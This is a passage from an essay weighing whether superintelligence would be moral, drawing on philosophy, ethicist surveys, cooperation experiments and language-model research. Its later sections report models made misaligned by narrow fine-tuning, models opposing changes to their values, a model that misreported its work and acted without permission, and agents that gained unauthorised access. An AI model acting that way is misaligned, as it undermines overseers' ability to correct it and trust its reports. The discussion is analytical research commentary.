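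Still, Petersen points out that Dung's reply doesn't fully apply while the machine is working out what its goal is. At that stage, it can't reject a moral consideration on the grounds that acting on it would lead to fewer paperclips, because it hasn't yet settled what counts as a paperclip. How it settles such questions could depend on its training, and good training might lead it towards ordinary human purposes. Once the goal is definite, the machine has the usual reason to protect it.

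Petersen concedes that his argument doesn't cover simple goals that need no learning. If engineers specify the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip exactly, the machine might have nothing left to interpret. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

### Understanding other people's pain

The philosopher David Pearce thinks that a machine indifferent to suffering doesn't fully understand it. His *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019) distinguishes knowing how a mind works from knowing what its experiences are like. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence would know both. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch on their own bodies. A being with a perfected version would feel your pain as its own, so it couldn't wantonly hurt you. Qualia Computing's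 *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) quotes his argument that a superintelligence is by definition not ignorant, and that it is ignorant not to grasp that other subjects of experience are as real as oneself.

If Pearce is right, Dung's distinction between understanding and motivation doesn't hold for pain, because being in pain already includes wanting it to stop. But we can know what pain is like without being in pain. Someone who once broke a leg understands the pain of a friend's broken leg quite well while feeling none herself, and her memory doesn't force her to help. Pearce's argument therefore requires the superintelligence to share the pain as it happens. A being that does could relieve its own distress by helping, but also by looking away or switching off its ability to share pain.

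In the comments on Pearce's piece, Gordon Worley objects that people understand others partly by using the mental machinery they use to understand themselves, but a superintelligence might predict people in some other way and never feel anything. *The Empathy Constraint* denies this, claiming that empathy and intelligence are the same kind of computation. If so, nobody could build a machine that planned superbly but had no empathy. That would be a serious objection to the thesis, but it needs evidence about how minds work, because defining "superintelligence" to include empathy won't stop an unfeeling machine from planning well.

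Pearce accepts that an unconscious machine could convert all the world's matter into bliss or misery without understanding what it is doing. Another commenter defends him by separating this kind of power from full understanding, and agrees that an unconscious AI could take over the world. So even if every full-spectrum mind is kind, an unconscious one could still be the first to colonise space, unless feeling other people's pain makes an agent better at expanding. Pearce's kind superintelligence also wouldn't favour humans in particular. He suggests that it might turn the matter in your body into a blissful "smart angel".

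### If moral judgement must motivate

According to motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right necessarily has some motivation to do it. Externalists think that someone can make this judgement and have no motivation to act on it. An argument against the orthogonality thesis combines internalism with two other claims.

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants.
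2. A superintelligence would find out which ones.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and thinks it unlikely. He admits that if it holds, it mostly defeats his argument that the machine would keep its goal. Dung notes that each premise is fairly popular on its own. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

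Many internalists hold a weaker view than the argument needs. Some think that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and the machine may be neither. On many versions of internalism, other aims can outweigh the moral motivation, so the machine could be somewhat reluctant to turn us into paperclips and still do it.

In his main reply, Dung grants the strongest version of internalism, on which moral judgement always motivates. He argues that even this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict how a clever mind will behave. A professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and never feel any urge to follow it. Strong internalists accept this and deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she recommends. When she says "ought", she may mean only what other people call an obligation, or she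 may not fully grasp the word. Dung treats the paperclip machine in the same way. If it says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, strong internalism implies that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung remarks is no comfort.

A realist can object that this reply contradicts the original supposition. The machine was supposed to know every moral truth, but if it can't sincerely judge that killing is wrong, it doesn't know that killing is wrong. The strong internalist has to accept this. But the machine could still predict exactly what a perfectly good person would say and do in any situation, and use those predictions to win people's trust and deceive them. Whatever it lacks doesn't seem to make it any worse at acquiring resources, which determine who gets the galaxies. Dung's reply therefore works against anyone who infers that a machine must be good because it is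 powerful. A philosopher who thinks that full intelligence includes appreciating reasons can deny that the machine is fully intelligent, but that wouldn't change what the machine can do.

The reply that other aims may outweigh the moral one helps Dung's side less than it seems to, because even a weak motive can decide what an agent does when acting on it requires little sacrifice. If the machine could turn all of the 20 billion or so reachable galaxies into paperclips, leaving ours alone would lose it only a tiny fraction of the paperclips. If it valued sparing us even a billionth as much as it valued all those paperclips, it would do better by its own standards to spare us, provided that we didn't threaten the rest of its plans. It would have no such reason if its desire for paperclips always took priority, however small the loss. And even if it spared us, it would still fill nearly all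 of the cosmos with paperclips.

A machine that always did what is right might not spare us either. Häggström recalls an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If, morally, we should produce as much pleasure as possible, such a machine would turn all matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine leaves us the Milky Way and converts everything else.

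### What would training produce?

These replies show that a knowledgeable, uncaring machine is hard to rule out, but they don't show that it is likely. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. Railton cites research on psychopaths, who seem to have other cognitive deficits. If he is right, a machine that learned to understand the world well would usually pick up moral sensitivity on the way, and its designers couldn't easily remove it without damaging its other abilities.

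Dung treats Railton's suggestion as another case of confusing moral understanding with moral motivation. That is fair if the machine learns only to recognise moral considerations. But if the same learning also shapes what the machine wants, the distinction doesn't show that it would gain the understanding without the motivation.

Dung also argues from how engineers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out, receives a numerical reward, and gets better at whatever earns more. Engineers can use almost any reward and get a system that is good at maximising it. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles for ever, which they do very competently although it achieves nothing anyone wanted. Dung concludes that skill and goals are independent in these systems. He leaves open whether a reward this simple could also produce a mind that is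 good at a wide range of complex tasks, and whether the conclusion extends to other training methods. Experiments on language models provide evidence on both questions.

Häggström credits Armstrong with a way to picture the disagreement, in which a machine's goal is a point that can move as the machine learns and reflects. The point can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but it always ends up at the moral truth if the Tall Order is right. There might instead be a limited number of resting places, some good and some terrible, and where the goal ended up would depend on where it started. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and a good starting point would matter a great deal.

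### Does the thesis make education pointless?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, quotes his objection that anyone who accepts this version seems unable to regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. Aaronson also finds it odd that a machine would master moral philosophy to deceive us but never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

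A commenter replies that knowledge improves people because most of them already have some moral goals. A child who learns that stealing hurts the victim may stop stealing, but a psychopath who learns the same thing has no reason to. Besides passing on information, teachers praise, scold, set an example and put children in the company of others, all of which can change what a child wants. All this is compatible with intelligence and goals varying independently among possible minds. The objection has more force against a claim about likelihood, because if learning regularly improves human motives, it might do the same for machines that learn in a similar way.

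Aaronson supports his view with the example of scientists in Nazi Germany. He thinks the academics who joined the Nazis were mostly second-rate, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions among the great physicists. Dung repeats the point in his summary of his paper, also called *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, and adds that most of the outstanding researchers soon left and spoke out against Hitler. But many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish and in danger, so their departure is weak evidence that intelligence gave them moral insight. Armstrong's own list includes the physicist Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate who became a committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme. Both lists consist of memorable names, so we can't infer from them how often cleverness and decency go together.

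## Human evidence: ethics professors, clever cooperators and clever criminals

Philosophers and economists have also studied people who weren't famous scientists. Their findings are easy to misread because "moral" can describe judgements about what is right, cooperation that benefits the cooperator, or conduct that requires a sacrifice. A shopkeeper who thinks cheating is wrong has made a moral judgement. If she gives correct change so that customers come back, she is cooperating for her own benefit. She makes a sacrifice if she runs after a tourist to return a £20 note, though she will never see them again.

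The third link in the optimist's argument, that good reasoners reach moral truth, is about judgement. The fourth, that they act on that truth, has to hold even when doing so works against their other goals, since even a paperclip machine would cooperate when that led to more paperclips.

### What ethicists say and what they do

If moral understanding motivates people, we might expect ethics professors to behave a little better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust tested this in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011). In 2009 they surveyed professors in five US states, and 58 per cent replied: 198 ethicists, 208 philosophers in other fields, and 167 professors from other departments. Respondents rated a list of acts on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Rust also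 sent the professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students, and counted the replies.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Never eat it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Think not answering students' emails is bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
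| Average replies to the three emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Think giving 10% of income to charity is good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Share of income a typical professor should give | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Share they gave in 2008 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Think giving blood is good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |

The two rows on shares of income leave out people who answered zero. Apart from the emails, the rows on behaviour rely on what the professors said about themselves, which isn't always reliable. Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three emails, only 31 per cent answered all of them. Some later explained that they took "student" to mean someone whose name they knew.

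Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but not much less likely to have eaten it the evening before, and that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Among ethicists, 27 per cent of those who condemned eating meat had eaten it the evening before, compared with 52 per cent of the rest. But they followed their view no more closely than the few professors outside philosophy who shared it, of whom 23 per cent had eaten meat.

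Ethicists similarly set the highest standard for how much a typical professor should give to charity, but gave about the same as colleagues outside philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Rust also promised half of the people they contacted a $10 donation to charity if they completed the survey. The promise raised the response rate from 59 to 67 per cent among the other philosophers and from 52 to 55 per cent among professors outside philosophy. Among ethicists it was 59 per cent with or without the promise.

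Schwitzgebel and Rust combined seven kinds of behaviour into a score out of 7, with a point for each act most philosophers would approve of. Ethicists averaged 4.4, other philosophers 4.3, and everyone else 4.5. A survey of this size could miss a slight advantage, but it would probably have detected one of half a point. Overall, ethicists were also no better at living up to their own opinions. The correlation between opinion and behaviour was 0.16 for them and 0.15 for each of the other groups, where 1 would be a perfect match.

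The strongest evidence in the ethicists' favour is that they were about twice as likely as professors outside philosophy to say they never ate meat from mammals. Most of these claims seem honest, because only 2 of the 110 people in the survey who said this also reported eating such meat the evening before.

### Why does knowing more ethics make so little difference?

Schwitzgebel and Rust compare four simple accounts of what moral reflection does. It might reveal moral truths and improve behaviour, which is what the optimist needs. It might reveal moral truths that people then ignore, in which case only the optimist's fourth link fails. It might change neither opinions nor behaviour. Or people might use it to find principles that excuse what they were going to do anyway.

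None of the four accounts fits all the results. Ethicists held more demanding views on eating meat, giving to charity and donating organs than professors outside philosophy did. This counts against the idea that reflection changes nothing, unless people with demanding views are more likely to become ethicists. If those views are closer to the truth, the results fit the account in which people discover what is right and ignore it.

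The voting data fit the last account best. In public records, all three groups voted about 1.1 times a year. But the correlation between how good people thought voting was and how often they voted was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers, and almost zero for the third group. Ethicists hadn't changed their behaviour to match their opinions, because then their voting rate would have differed from the other groups'. More probably, they had adjusted their opinions of voting to justify how often they already voted.

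Schwitzgebel and Rust think that it is too early for strong conclusions, but that the evidence so far is probably enough to reject the claim that ethicists behave better on average. Reflection might still help some people and give others excuses, so that the two effects cancel out. Ethicists might have been worse than average before they studied ethics, or they might spend their working hours on hypothetical cases such as runaway trolleys and seldom think about their own lives. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) suggest that their results challenge the view that explicit reasoning has much power over how people act.

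Schwitzgebel and Rust note in *The Behavior of Ethicists* that they had led every published quantitative study of the question up to then, so it matters that others have since repeated the survey. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schoenegger and Wagner, 2019) reports a survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on the great majority of issues, and on some issues ethicists and other philosophers were more lenient than their colleagues. The exception was meat, which ethicists judged more harshly and reported eating less often. But meat consumption differed much more between the American and European samples than between ethicists and their colleagues, so where people lived seems to have mattered more than whether they studied ethics.

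*The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022) repeated the survey in mainland China and added questions inspired by Confucian virtues, such as whether it is wrong to break an appointment without a good reason. It too found no significant difference between ethicists and other professors on most issues. On academic fees and vegetarianism, however, ethicists held stricter views and reported acting on them. Only 368 of the 4,482 professors reached, about 8 per cent, replied, so the sample may be unusual. The Chinese professors tended to believe that ethical reflection makes people behave better.

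An experiment with students gives the optimist more support. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports that Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer compared students' university meal-plan purchases before and after a philosophy class on the ethics of eating animals. Meat's share of spending fell from 52 to 45 per cent and showed no sign of rising again during the two months of data. These were real purchases, so the students weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But a class brings social pressure and vivid examples as well as arguments, and it may have moved students mainly because they already disliked cruelty to animals.

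All of these studies are about how much people have thought about ethics, and an ethicist may be no more intelligent than a chemist. The surveys matter to the optimist's argument because they show that someone can be an expert in ethics and behave like everyone else, but they don't compare more and less intelligent people.

### Why high scorers cooperated more

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, did make that comparison. They recruited 792 people through the University of Warwick, nearly all of them students who had never taken a course in game theory. In the main treatments, participants took an intelligence test and returned two days later to play games for money with others who had similar scores. They didn't know how the researchers had sorted them, and hardly anyone guessed.

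The best-known game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 48 points, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play again. Otherwise, each player moved on to a new partner.

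At first the two groups behaved alike. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent among the high scorers but stayed at around 40 per cent among the low scorers. A selfish player who thought ahead would also have cooperated, so this difference doesn't show that intelligent people are nicer. Suppose there are only two plans: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for the rest of the game. The table gives the total payoff a player can expect from one partner.

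| Chance of another round | Player's plan | Total if the partner also starts by cooperating | Total if the partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Cooperate until the partner defects | 192 | 87 |
| 75% | Always defect | 125 | 100 |
| 50% | Cooperate until the partner defects | 96 | 37 |
| 50% | Always defect | 75 | 50 |

With a 75 per cent chance of another round, cooperating gains 67 points against a cooperative partner and loses 13 against a defector, so it is the better plan for anyone who expects more than about one partner in six to cooperate. With a 50 per cent chance, that threshold rises to nearly two in five. The calculation doesn't involve concern for the partner, and it would be the same if the partner were a machine with the same two plans.

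Proto and colleagues also ran this shorter game. Apart from one unusual session, cooperation was low in both groups, so the high scorers didn't cooperate regardless of the circumstances. They were also no more likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. When the researchers sorted people by agreeableness instead of intelligence, the more agreeable group cooperated more at first, but the effect faded.

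Three other games help to explain what the high scorers were doing differently.

- In the stag hunt, hunting a stag together earns each player 48 points, and a player who goes after a hare earns 25. Nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is hunting the stag. Both groups soon cooperated and kept doing so.
- In the battle of the sexes, the players have to choose different actions. One then gets 48 points and the other 25, and they get nothing if they choose the same action. Both groups learned to take turns, and high scorers were only slightly quicker.
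- In a version with a compromise, both players can settle for 48 points, but one who grabs more while the other compromises gets 52 and leaves the other with 12. High scorers compromised more often.

Intelligence made a large difference only when players had to choose between a small immediate gain and a larger later one. Players with lower intelligence scores were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which earned them two extra points and usually ended the cooperation. Proto and colleagues compare this with "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule correctly and still fail to follow it. Small differences in how often players lapse add up over several rounds. If each player has a 5 per cent chance of lapsing in each round, a pair has about a 74 per cent chance of getting through three more rounds without a lapse, compared with 94 per cent if each player's chance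 is 1 per cent.

The high scorers' foresight also helped their partners. When Proto and colleagues mixed people of different abilities, cooperation rose among both high and low scorers. The high scorers earned more at first, but the two groups' earnings converged by the end, so they don't seem to have exploited the low scorers. A person of any given ability earned about three points less per round in a session of low scorers than in a mixed one. This is good news for anyone living among intelligent agents, as long as those agents benefit from cooperating.

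But foresight may not be the whole explanation. Proto and colleagues describe an earlier trust game experiment by Burks and others, in which one player decided how much to hand over and the other then responded. Players met only once, so the second player had nothing to gain by being generous. More intelligent people handed over more when they went first. When they went second, they gave more than others did to partners who had been generous, and less to partners who hadn't. Giving more to generous partners cost them money, so it is better evidence of concern for fairness than anything in the repeated games, though only of fairness towards people who had treated them well.

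Cooperation also depends on what clever players know about their partners. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. The more intelligent players trusted partners of lower ability less. In a battle of the sexes game where the two outcomes weren't very unequal, they tried to force the one they preferred instead of taking turns.

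### Crime, callousness and moral opinions

Convicted criminals tend to score below average on intelligence tests. This does not by itself show that intelligence makes people behave better, because poverty could produce the same pattern. Suppose intelligence has no effect on how people behave, and courts convict 10 per cent of poor men and 2 per cent of rich men, whatever their intelligence. If 60 per cent of low scorers and 20 per cent of high scorers are poor, courts will convict 6.8 per cent of low scorers and 3.6 per cent of high scorers.

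Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with similar incomes and schooling, but doing so may hide part of intelligence's effect on crime. A boy who does well in tests is likely to stay at school longer and find a better job, and both may keep him out of trouble. Comparing brothers is useful because they share a home and usually a neighbourhood, although they still have different friends and teachers.

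Conviction records also leave out offenders who got away with it, and a clever embezzler may not appear in any crime statistics. If two groups commit the same number of burglaries, but the police solve half of one group's and only 30 per cent of the more careful group's, the more careful group will look more law-abiding.

Even if intelligent people commit fewer crimes, this may only be because they are better at seeing that crime would probably leave them worse off. A thief who takes £500 with a one in ten chance of losing a £30,000 salary has an expected net loss of £2,500. He doesn't have to care about his victim to work this out. As in the prisoner's dilemma, intelligence would then lead people to behave decently only when it benefits them, and the same man might steal if he were sure nobody could catch him.

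Psychopathic traits are closer to what worries Bostrom, because they include callousness and a lack of remorse. Suppose callousness follows a bell curve and has a correlation of −0.3 with intelligence. Among people two standard deviations above average in intelligence, who are cleverer than about 98 per cent of people, most would be less callous than average, but about 26 per cent would be more callous. If a single launch can settle galaxies, these exceptions matter more than the character of the typical clever person.

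Psychologists also measure "moral foundations", the kinds of consideration people treat as morally relevant, such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. If intelligent people put less weight on authority or purity, it wouldn't follow that they had more moral insight. A liberal might say they had seen through old taboos, while a conservative might say they had lost sight of something valuable. Anyone who counts this as progress must first decide which foundations deserve weight, much as Huemer has to assume that history's reformers were right. Schooling is a confounder here too, because intelligent people spend more years at universities and may pick up opinions common there.

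### From humans to other minds

Almost everyone in these studies grew up wanting other people's approval, and most felt some sympathy for others and some shame at being caught out. Better reasoning may improve behaviour only in minds that already have such feelings, just as fertiliser makes wheat grow taller only where somebody has sown it. The studies are therefore weak evidence that intelligence would produce good behaviour in a mind without those feelings.

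More studies of the same kind wouldn't settle this. The 792 people in the experiment by Proto and colleagues share one evolutionary history, so we could test another thousand and learn more about humans, but we wouldn't learn whether intelligence has the same effect in a mind with a different history. The range of intelligence was also narrow, since the cleverest student was far closer to the least clever than to a mind that could plan the settlement of a galaxy.

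Cooperation is especially hard to extrapolate because the students had equal power. Each could punish a defector by refusing to cooperate again. Suppose one player were so much stronger that the other always had to cooperate. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, the stronger player could expect 200 points from defecting every time and 192 from cooperating. A selfish player with the foresight that led the high scorers to cooperate would now exploit its partner. A superintelligence might be in this position with humans, though probably not with rivals as strong as itself.

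The disappointing results for ethicists may not carry over to other minds either. Professors eat meat they think they shouldn't partly because they enjoy it, their friends eat it, and changing a habit is tedious. A mind with no appetite and no old habits might find it much easier to do what it judged right, if it cared about that at all. But it could also be much better than a professor at inventing excuses. Which of these would matter more depends on what the mind wanted, and we can't learn that by surveying ethics professors.

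## Language models: moral judgement and conduct as capability grows

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the first non-human reasoners on which anyone can test the optimist's third and fourth links. They have no genes to pass on and no childhood. Because developers make them in many sizes, researchers can put the same moral questions to a model that barely understands them and to one that does advanced mathematics. That range of ability is far wider than in any group of students.

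But models aren't the independent minds that such a test ideally needs. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, mostly written by people. The text includes sermons, court judgments and advice columns, so to predict it well, a model has to learn what people tend to say about right and wrong. Developers then train the model further, often by having people rate its answers, to be helpful, polite and unwilling to assist with crimes.

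A larger model could give better moral answers because it has worked out more of what is right, imitates people more accurately, or has learned more exactly what raters like. Only the first explanation would support the claim that good reasoners reach moral truth. A capable model that had never read any human ethics would be a much better test of that claim, but it is hard to see how anyone could train one on human text.

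### Advice from a model and from an ethicist

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, asked 900 people to rate advice on 50 dilemmas. The advice came from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in *The New York Times*. The Decoder reports that the raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but not significantly different in nuance. In another experiment, people also rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary participants.

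An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them that GPT-4 had written some. According to The Psychologist, readers tended to find GPT-4's evaluations more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than the human ones. Undergraduates had written the human evaluations. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to writing style.

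Developers had already trained these models to get high ratings, so the ratings are a poor guide to whether the models' moral advice is right or merely pleasing. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also urges caution about such tests, given how difficult the column's questions are. Still, the results count against one reason for pessimism, because they show that a machine with no human upbringing can produce moral advice that most readers find sensible.

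### Do more capable models reason better about ethics?

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of models with between 270 million and a trillion parameters (the numbers that are set during training). Each model decided thousands of cases in which a self-driving car can't avoid killing someone. Takemoto measured how strongly its choices depended on nine factors, such as the victims' age, their number, and whether they were crossing legally. He then compared this pattern with 40 million decisions that people around the world had made in the Moral Machine, an online experiment.

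Larger models came closer to the human pattern. Their distance from it fell by about 21 per cent with every tenfold increase in size, so a model a thousand times larger was about half as far away. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, and the reasoning helped small models most.

But a model that comes closer to people's judgements isn't necessarily right. The nine factors include the victims' sex, social status and physical fitness. To the extent that the human participants favoured high-status or athletic victims, a model that ignored those traits would score worse. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) illustrates the general point with a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematical questions, which would copy their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

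*MoReBench* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to measuring reasoning, using 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, experts in moral philosophy listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and another language model checked the tested model's reasoning against the list. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention that pupils who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in tournaments. The experts' lists don't favour a particular verdict. When two groups of experts wrote careful arguments for opposite conclusions, the two sets of arguments received almost the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55.

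The table shows the percentage of criteria that the largest and smallest tested models in each family met on two parts of the test.

| Family | Weighing considerations logically: largest model | Smallest model | Avoiding harmful recommendations: largest model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| Claude 4 | 43.3 | 51.1 | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 26.9 | 28.4 | 79.7 | 76.5 |
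| GPT-oss | 47.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 83.9 | 84.2 |

The largest model didn't get the best overall score in any of the five families. One likely reason is that smaller models write out more of their steps, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* therefore includes a second score that is adjusted for length. A model that scores 60 in 3,000 characters gets 20, and one that scores 50 in 2,000 characters gets 25. On that score, the largest model came first in four of the five families, so whether scores rise with size depends on how much the score should reward brevity.

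General ability predicted moral reasoning scores no better. Their correlations with results on tests of mathematics, coding, general reasoning and popularity with users ranged from −0.25 to 0.22. But the comparison covers only about 14 models, all strong for 2025 and since overtaken, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

These results are compatible with Takemoto's, whose smallest models were far weaker than any in the table. Capability may help a lot at first and much less later. Training also seems to matter. Developers work hard on avoiding harmful recommendations, and models met 81 per cent of the criteria for this on average, but only 48 per cent of those for weighing considerations against one another.

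### More orderly choices, and more similar ones

A model could reason well about morality and still have bad values, so other researchers have studied what models choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each model had to name the outcome it preferred. The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, so a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. "Preference" here means only a tendency to choose one thing over another.

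They then looked for a set of scores, one for each outcome, that would predict the choices. In their statistical model each score varies a little around an average, so the predicted choice goes from near chance to nearly certain as the gap between two outcomes' scores grows. The scores predicted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, but the rate was below 1 per cent for the largest models.

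More capable models also ranked the outcomes more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers trained them on overlapping text. If so, the models' agreement is weak evidence that any of their rankings is right.

Consistent choices can still be bad, as Gibbard's coherent Caligula illustrates. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's. Larger models' choices went more strongly against gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but also against having their values changed in the future. The second result is less reassuring, and is what Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would lead us to expect.

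Critics think the lack of a neutral option produces much of this. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale, where the model had to favour one side, it ranked some countries above others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" every time. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for 24 models, which answered that two options were equal or that it depended in 48 to 100 per cent of direct questions about their preferences when those answers were allowed.

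A forced choice can therefore make indifference look like a preference. But it can't produce the whole pattern by itself, because an indifferent model that answered at random would produce many cycles. The model must be following some consistent rule, though it could do so without caring about the outcomes. For example, a diner who doesn't care what she eats but always orders the alphabetically first dish will choose consistently.

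Neutral answers are hard to interpret too, because developers train models not to take sides. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) defends forced choices as a way around this training. Khan and colleagues also tested only one model on the value of lives, so their result doesn't show whether choices become more orderly as models grow.

A better test of whether a model has values is whether its ranking of options predicts what it does elsewhere. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found equally orderly rankings in seven newer models, with scores that predicted about 94 per cent of new choices, but it also reports a gap between those rankings and the models' behaviour.

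Even the orderliness of models' preferences may depend on the question asked. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had models estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, she should want £10 to swap the first for the second. The models' estimates were too inconsistent in this respect for one set of values to explain them. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, but the result suggests caution about inferring a general system of values from one kind of question.

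### One bad habit and many others

Developers can also change a model's values while leaving most of its skill intact. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained capable models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending dangerous acts or claiming that AIs should rule over humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security.

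The models could still hold a fluent conversation, so a loss of intelligence is a poor explanation for the change. The change is better evidence that skill and values can vary independently, as the orthogonality thesis implies, at least in minds like these. It also suggests that a model's good behaviour doesn't follow from its intelligence, since a little further training can undo some of that behaviour.

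But training in one bad habit brought others with it, so the experiment doesn't suggest that developers can adjust each value separately. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven. They tried several training schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training also partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. What a model has already learned therefore affects how its values change. If good habits spread in the same way, designers might not have to teach every virtue separately, but these experiments tested only a bad habit.

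### A more capable model that was less honest

Models now carry out long tasks on their own, so developers can observe their conduct as well as their answers. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than the company's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

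In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and preventing "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. This suggests that better performance and worse conduct could have the same cause, because a model that tries harder to finish a task will find more ways around obstacles, including rules.

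One model doesn't establish a trend, and neither do the other incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic's model Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. These incidents show that a skilled model can still act without restraint. But weaker models might have been unable to break in, so a rise in such incidents could reflect greater ability without any change in values.

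OpenAI's decision also suggests a selection effect in the evidence. If companies release only the models that pass their safety tests, researchers who study released models may find that capability and good behaviour are correlated, even if they aren't correlated among all the models companies train.

### What people infer from a clever machine

Many people expect more intelligent machines to be more moral. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies of this expectation, with 3,895 participants. In the main studies, British participants read about an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as extremely high or very low, and others that a breakthrough had suddenly made the agent far more intelligent. In both cases, people expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral.

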